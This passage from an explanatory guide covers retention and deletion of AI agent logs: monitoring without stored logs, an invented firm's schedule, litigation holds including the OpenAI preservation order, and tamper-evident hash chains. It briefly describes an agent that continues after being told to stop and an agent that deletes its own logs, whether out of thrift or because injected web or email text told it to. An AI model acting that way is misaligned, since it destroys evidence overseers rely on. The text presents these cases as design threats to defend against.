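An intruder can't steal a log that the provider never kept. Checks on individual requests can also stop a harmful answer before anyone receives it, whereas a scan of stored data finds it only afterwards.

These checks on individual requests can also cover earlier parts of an agent's run, because each request usually repeats the earlier messages. A filter on the fiftieth request can therefore examine the first 49 steps as well. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after someone tells it to stop. A filter could often detect that from one request, unless context compaction had removed the instruction.

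A filter of this kind still can't check other runs or accounts. If the principal kept no records either, nobody can reconstruct what happened. The eligibility rules that Ezell and colleagues suggest for such contracts wouldn't stop someone with a stolen login. Zero retention without cross-session checks is therefore easiest to defend for an agent with few powers, such as one that reformats documents and can't send anything.

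### Evidence that detection works

Anthropic's September announcement and OpenAI's August preview give no detection rates, nor do Metz, Abdullahi and Help Net Security in their reports on the November launch. The many approving customer statements in the announcements are evidence that customers like having control of their data, but not that the monitors find attacks. OpenAI's documentation cites a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing, which a prospective customer should check for test results.

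A useful test would run the same constructed attacks, mixed with ordinary traffic, through the same monitor twice, once with the provider keeping the logs and once with the customer keeping them. It would compare how many attacks the monitor found, and how quickly, at the same rate of false flags. The attacks need to be the same because, with a separate set of 100 for each arrangement, finding 90 in one and 85 in the other could easily be chance.

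Results should be reported separately for attacks within one account, across several accounts of one customer, and across several customers. Within one customer, who holds the logs probably makes little difference, because the software could examine the same text in either place. This may not hold across customers, because separate stores may limit what the monitor can compare.

The test also has to include people, because if a monitor flags 90% of attacks and the security team follows up half of those flags, only 45% of attacks lead to action. With a customer's consent, the provider could plant a harmless imitation of an attack in the customer's traffic and record whether the security team reported it and how long that took.

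*OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private AI services, uses tamper-proof software logs and *remote attestation*, in which hardware gives outsiders a signed statement of what software it is running. These can help customers verify who is able to read their data, but not whether a monitor misses attacks. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. An update could change what the monitor looks for, so earlier test results might no longer apply.

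### Naming the holder and the readers

Eight members of a group representing large financial firms helped Anthropic define what banks would need. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they worked through who holds the data, who holds the keys, what the automated review can see, and when a person may look. An operator of any size can answer the same questions for each copy of its logs, including copies held by outside services.

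When an agent has wide powers, an operator with a working security team has good reason to keep the records itself and have them monitored across sessions. An operator with nobody to review alerts may be safer leaving the monitoring data with the provider, if that data can be shared. In both cases the operator needs its own full logs for later investigations.

Within the operator's organisation, the people who run the agent shouldn't be the only ones who receive its flags, since a flag may be about their own mistake. The operator should name a reviewer outside that team and a deputy, and set a deadline in days. A pattern across sessions takes time to appear, so the earliest transcripts may be nearly 30 days old when the flag arrives. If the monitor connects a request from 27 days ago with one from this morning, the reviewer has three days to save the older one before it is deleted.

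## Put the schedule into operation: tiers, holds and deletion

Larkfield is an invented training company in Ireland. In 2028 it runs an agent that answers applicants' questions, collects their certificates and ranks them for places on vocational courses. Annex III of the AI Act covers admission to education and training, so the agent would normally be high-risk, and the six-month legal minimum applies to its logs. Larkfield's engineers also test each new version of the agent on made-up applicants. The company keeps separate records of which staff approved the agent's rankings and who opened which log.

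### One firm's schedule

| Log | Full-log period | Summary period | Holder | Deletion method | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test runs | 12 months | None | Larkfield's engineering storage | A storage rule deletes each day's file | They contain little personal data, so they are cheap to hold while slow problems come to light |
| Applicant agent | 110 days | Event records until day 190 | Larkfield's own cloud account, with keys under the security lead | Destroy the session's key, then delete the encrypted file; delete event records by date | Full logs are costly to hold, but the law sets a six-month minimum |
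| Approvals and log access | 12 months | None, since the entries are already short | A separate account that the agent's team can't change | Delete the oldest block and keep its final hash | They should outlast the applicant logs they explain |

The test runs contain almost nothing about real people, so Larkfield puts their carrying cost at $30 a month for each monthly batch. With the other inputs from the main example, the formula gives 14.1 months. Larkfield rounds this down to 12 so that the test logs expire together with the records of who opened them. The rounding costs about $30 per batch. Replacing old test logs with summaries would save a similarly small amount, so Larkfield doesn't do it.

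The applicant logs contain exam results and sometimes a note about a disability. Larkfield estimates their carrying cost at $1,000 a month, mostly expected loss from a leak. The formula then gives 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is well short of the legal minimum.

Keeping the full logs for the other 2.4 months would cost about $2,400 per batch, for an expected benefit of about $1,650. Larkfield instead keeps only the event records until day 190. If these cost a twentieth as much to keep as the full logs, the extra months cost about $120. Each event record contains the applicant's number and previous school, the course, the rank, the criteria the agent applied, the model and prompt versions, and any correction by staff. A reviewer could use these fields to notice if the agent had begun to rank applicants from one school lower. The software writes the event records separately from the first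 day, so nobody has to extract them from a full log just before it is deleted.

This works only if the AI Act's minimum retention period doesn't cover full logs, which is still unsettled. If it does, Larkfield will have to keep them for 190 days too, which by its own estimates would leave it about $750 worse off per batch.

The two-stage formula might allow Larkfield to delete the full logs before 110 days if event records had proved useful in past investigations. Larkfield has no past investigations to test this on, so it keeps the 110-day period.

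Suppose someone applies on 3 March 2028. The full session log expires on 21 June and the event records on 9 September, while the staff approval record lasts until March 2029. Every night, a program reads each record's type, creation date and hold status, deletes whatever is due, and reports how many records it deleted.

### When to suspend deletion

In the United States, a company has to suspend routine deletion of relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of news organisations suing OpenAI, cite a 2003 ruling, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, for this duty. Larkfield places a hold in more situations than that:

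- a lawsuit, or a letter that threatens one
- a request from a court or regulator
- a complaint about a particular decision
- an alert or suspicion that an agent has done something outside its task

Any employee can place a temporary 14-day hold. An unnecessary hold does little harm in two weeks, but nobody can recover a deleted log. Within the 14 days, the company's lawyer either confirms the hold and defines its scope or lets it lapse.

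Suppose the applicant complains on 5 June that the agent ignored a certificate. The session is 94 days old, so its full log is due to be deleted in 16 days. The hold should cover that session, the run that ranked the applicants for that course, and the prompt version in use at the time. The event records for the other applicants on the course are probably enough to compare rankings. Logs about other courses can expire as usual.

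Each hold's entry lists the reason for the hold, the sessions and dates it covers, the person who confirmed it and a review date no more than 90 days away. The lawyer lifts the hold once the dispute is over and no other hold covers the same records. If a court ordered the hold, only the court can end it. The team that runs the agent can place holds but can't lift them. When a hold ends, the program deletes any overdue records that night and doesn't start a new retention period.

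### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's experience shows why a company should have a way to select records before it needs one. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles, and other news organisations followed. They claim, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for its users, so users' conversations are potential evidence. OpenAI kept most conversations but continued to remove those that users had deleted or started as temporary chats, normally within 30 days.

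In January 2025 the news organisations asked the court to order OpenAI to keep everything. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said it would do so without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed it to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion. She was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete the evidence.

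OpenAI (2025) objected on 3 June that there was no evidence for this concern. It said it already kept tens of billions of conversations, from which the plaintiffs could take a representative sample. It argued that keeping the rest would take months of engineering work and override its users' privacy choices, and that the order had no end date. OpenAI also pointed out that customers of its API, the service for software developers, couldn't delete individual logs, so they had no way to remove evidence of what they had done.

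Some of these objections are good reasons to limit a hold. US rules require only reasonable steps to preserve evidence, in proportion to the needs of the case. Wang asked for a way to test whether deleted conversations differed from retained ones, and at a hearing in May she endorsed OpenAI's proposal to compare samples. If the two groups are alike, there is much less reason to keep all the deleted conversations.

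The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most API customers, but not those with zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI moved the preserved data to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, when the two sides reached an agreement that Wang approved in October. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving outputs from certain accounts. In late October OpenAI was still storing data from April to September and had not given it to the plaintiffs.

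A hold of the same length on all of Larkfield's applicant logs would increase its store of full logs from 110 days' worth to 246.

The logs that OpenAI later had to hand over seem to have come mostly from its ordinary archive. The plaintiffs had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, and accepted a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then objected on privacy grounds to producing the whole sample, and a Times spokesperson replied that no user's privacy was at risk (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*). On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to produce the anonymised sample (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026)). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing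 protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

OpenAI delivered the 20 million conversations in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, then a less redacted version in January. The news plaintiffs quote Wang as calling the first version unusable. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the order and had to replace over a million conversations in the sample, about 5%, because the originals were gone. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the company deleted billions of logs. OpenAI denies violating the order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). It had told the court in 2025 that it was preserving the text of new consumer and API conversations.

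An operator can avoid a dispute like the one over the missing conversations by copying held records, on the day it selects them, to storage that the deletion program can't reach. It should also keep the copies searchable. The plaintiffs complain that OpenAI made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them for long-term storage.

The case is a warning against keeping data without a clear use for it. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on providing evidence. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would have collected less. An operator that promises deletion after 30 days should tell its users that a court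 can suspend deletion.

But keeping fewer logs can also leave a defendant without evidence it could use. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI searched its own API logs for the examples in the Times's complaint soon after receiving it. Deleting logs on schedule is normally lawful, but deleting them once someone expects a dispute can lead to sanctions.

### Deleting content from a tamper-evident log

In the usual kind of chained log, a *hash chain*, each record contains a hash of the record before it.

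Suppose records 41 to 43 in Larkfield's approval log show that the agent submitted a ranking, a staff member rejected it, and the agent submitted it again. If an intruder removes record 42, the hash stored in record 43 no longer matches the record before it. Correcting record 43 would change that record's own hash, so the mismatch would move to record 44, and so on to the end of the log. If Larkfield has stored the hash of a later record somewhere else, it can detect the change even if the intruder rewrites the rest of the log.

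Schneier and Kelsey described hash-chained audit logs in 1999, and Crosby and Wallach made large logs faster to check in 2009 by arranging the hashes in a tree. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine both methods in a recorder for agents. They edited and deleted events at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The chain alone revealed the changes at nine positions but not those to the last event, because no later record contained its hash. Adding a combined hash for every 100 events revealed those changes too.

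Neither method can reveal an event that never reached the recorder. If an intruder takes over the machine and deletes the end of the log, only a copy elsewhere will show that entries are missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues also publish the combined hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events, so that two companies in a dispute can check the log without trusting each other. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

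To allow lawful deletion without breaking the chain, the recorder keeps the content out of it:

1. The software encrypts the content of each event and stores it separately.
2. The chained record contains the time, the tool name and a hash of the content, but not the content itself.
3. When the content is due for deletion, the operator destroys the key. Nobody can then decrypt the content, including any copies of the encrypted file.
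4. The chained record hasn't changed, so every later hash still matches. An auditor can see that the event happened and that nobody has altered its record.

The software in *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a master secret to calculate a key for each group of events, then uses that group key to calculate each event's key. Deleting one event's key therefore achieves nothing, because the software can calculate it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator has to destroy or re-encrypt the group key and make sure that nobody can recreate it from the master secret.

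Larkfield avoids this by generating a random key for each session. It can then erase one applicant's session without affecting anyone else's. It can also give an investigator the keys to three sessions without exposing the rest. Anyone who obtained a group key in a lawsuit could read every session in the group.

The hash that remains can also reveal the content if it was short and easy to guess, such as the name of a common disability. Someone could hash every likely answer and look for a match. To prevent this, the software can add a random value to the content before hashing it and destroy that value together with the key.

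Whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining metadata reveals about a person, and Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it does. Larkfield therefore deletes the encrypted files as well. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers may prohibit customers from logging it. An operator that wants reasoning traces should check that its contract allows logging them, then add them to the encrypted content.

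The approval log needs a different method because each record expires as a whole. Larkfield deletes the oldest month, keeps the hash of that month's last record and adds a signed note of the deletion. The remaining chain can then be checked from that hash onwards.

### Backups, copies and agent memory

Ordinary deletion leaves backups untouched. If Larkfield deleted an applicant's log on day 110 but kept backups for 30 days, the content would survive until day 140. Destroying the log's encryption key makes both the log and its backups unreadable, as long as the backups don't contain the key. Larkfield backs up its keys separately and keeps those backups for seven days, so the content becomes unrecoverable by day 117. If Larkfield restores the log store from a backup, it runs the deletion program before anyone can open the logs.

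Readable copies outside the store are harder to control, because destroying a key doesn't erase text that an engineer has pasted into a support ticket. Larkfield lists every place where its software or staff copy logs, such as search indexes, debugging exports and outside services. Each copy has its own deletion date, which can't be later than the original's unless someone gives a reason.

An agent's long-term memory can also bring deleted content back. In the loop that Pirch and colleagues describe, the runtime retrieves relevant memories at the start of each task and puts them in the model's instructions. Suppose the agent saves a note that an applicant is dyslexic and needs extra time. Larkfield deletes the session's log on day 110. When the applicant writes again in September, the runtime loads the note, and the same fact enters a new log, which Larkfield keeps for another 110 days.

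Larkfield therefore tags each memory with the ID of its original session, and the nightly program deletes the memory together with that session's log. If the agent will need a fact after that, such as the extra time, a staff member moves it to the applicant's file, which has its own purpose and retention period.

### Why the agent must not choose what to delete

Deleting old logs would save very little money and could destroy the only evidence of a mistake. But if the disk is filling up and the agent has a general instruction not to waste the company's resources, it might take that as a reason to delete them.

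The agent is badly placed to judge which logs matter. If it misunderstood a task, it may well regard the log of that run as routine. Someone could also hide instructions in a web page or email telling it to clear its history. Even if the agent chose honestly which logs to delete, an investigator who found a gap could not rule out a cover-up and would have less reason to trust the remaining records.

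Telling the agent "never delete logs" is not enough to prevent this. Pirch and colleagues compare the language model to an untrusted user of an operating system, and the runtime to the part of the system that controls what users may do. They point out that later text can lead the model to disregard written security guidance. In all four agents they tested, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. The storage system should therefore enforce the restriction. Larkfield's agent has an account that can add log entries but can't change or delete them, and the keys are in a system the agent can't reach.

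The agent can still help save resources. It can report that the disk is filling up, avoid copying a certificate into its notes when a reference would do, and suggest a shorter retention period for a type of file. Its temporary files stay in a folder for a week, in case someone needs them to explain a recent run, and then the nightly program deletes them.

People set the rules that the program applies. At Larkfield the security lead owns the schedule, with advice from the lawyer and the data protection officer, and the team that runs the agent can only propose changes. Anyone who wants to delete a record early, for example to answer an erasure request, needs a second person's approval. The program blocks the deletion if a hold covers the record. Each early deletion leaves a log entry with the record's identifier, the reason and both names, but none of the deleted content.

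### Signs of a bad schedule

| Sign | Measure | When Larkfield acts |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations ended by expired logs | Share of investigations that needed a record which the schedule had already deleted | The share is well above 30%, or one such case was serious |
| Records past their date | Number of records older than their period and not under a hold | Any record is more than a week late |
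| Holds never lifted | Number of holds past their review date, and share of stored records under a hold | Any hold is 30 days past its review date |
| Logs nobody has queried | For each type of record, time since an investigation last used it | Two years without any use |

Larkfield accepts that some problems will come to light after it has deleted the full logs. With logs kept for 3.6 months, the formula gives that share as about 30%. But at the rate in the main example, one problem in about four years of logs, the company will never have enough cases to measure the share reliably. It is better off studying each case to see whether the event records were enough to answer the question and how late the problem was discovered.

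Software can count overdue records if each record has a retention period that a program can read. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) similarly uses several language models to turn a written privacy policy into rules that software can check, and each rule includes a retention period. A count in the main log store misses copies elsewhere, so every quarter Larkfield also picks ten sessions that should have expired and searches its backups, exports, search indexes and agent memory for their identifiers and a few distinctive phrases.

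A single hold that covers half the store is probably too broad, even if its review date hasn't arrived. A hold can also still be in force after the person who placed it has left, so responsibility for each hold belongs to a job title and passes to whoever takes over that job.

Unqueried logs are the weakest of these signs. If problems occur once every four years on average, any two-year period has about a 60% chance of passing without one, so a log that nobody has needed yet may still be worth keeping. Two years without use is therefore a reason to run a drill, in which someone picks an old run and tries to answer the usual questions about what the agent did, who approved it and why. If, for example, the screenshots add nothing in several drills, Larkfield stops recording them.

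### When to change the periods

Larkfield checks these measures every quarter and reviews the whole schedule once a year. Some events call for an immediate review:

- The agent gets a new tool, or access to money or a new kind of personal data.
- A problem comes to light after its full log has expired.
- A relevant law changes, or a regulator explains which records the AI Act's minimum covers.
- A leak, or a near miss, shows that the estimated carrying cost was too low.

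At each review, the company updates its estimates of discovery delay, carrying cost and the value of a log, and recalculates the retention periods. It keeps the current period if the new one differs by less than a month, because the estimates aren't that precise.

Larkfield doesn't shorten a retention period while it expects a dispute over the records, unless its lawyer has first placed a hold on everything relevant. Even without a dispute, it waits 30 days before applying a shorter period, so that anyone who needs the older logs can ask for a hold. A longer period takes effect the same day, before the next nightly deletion.
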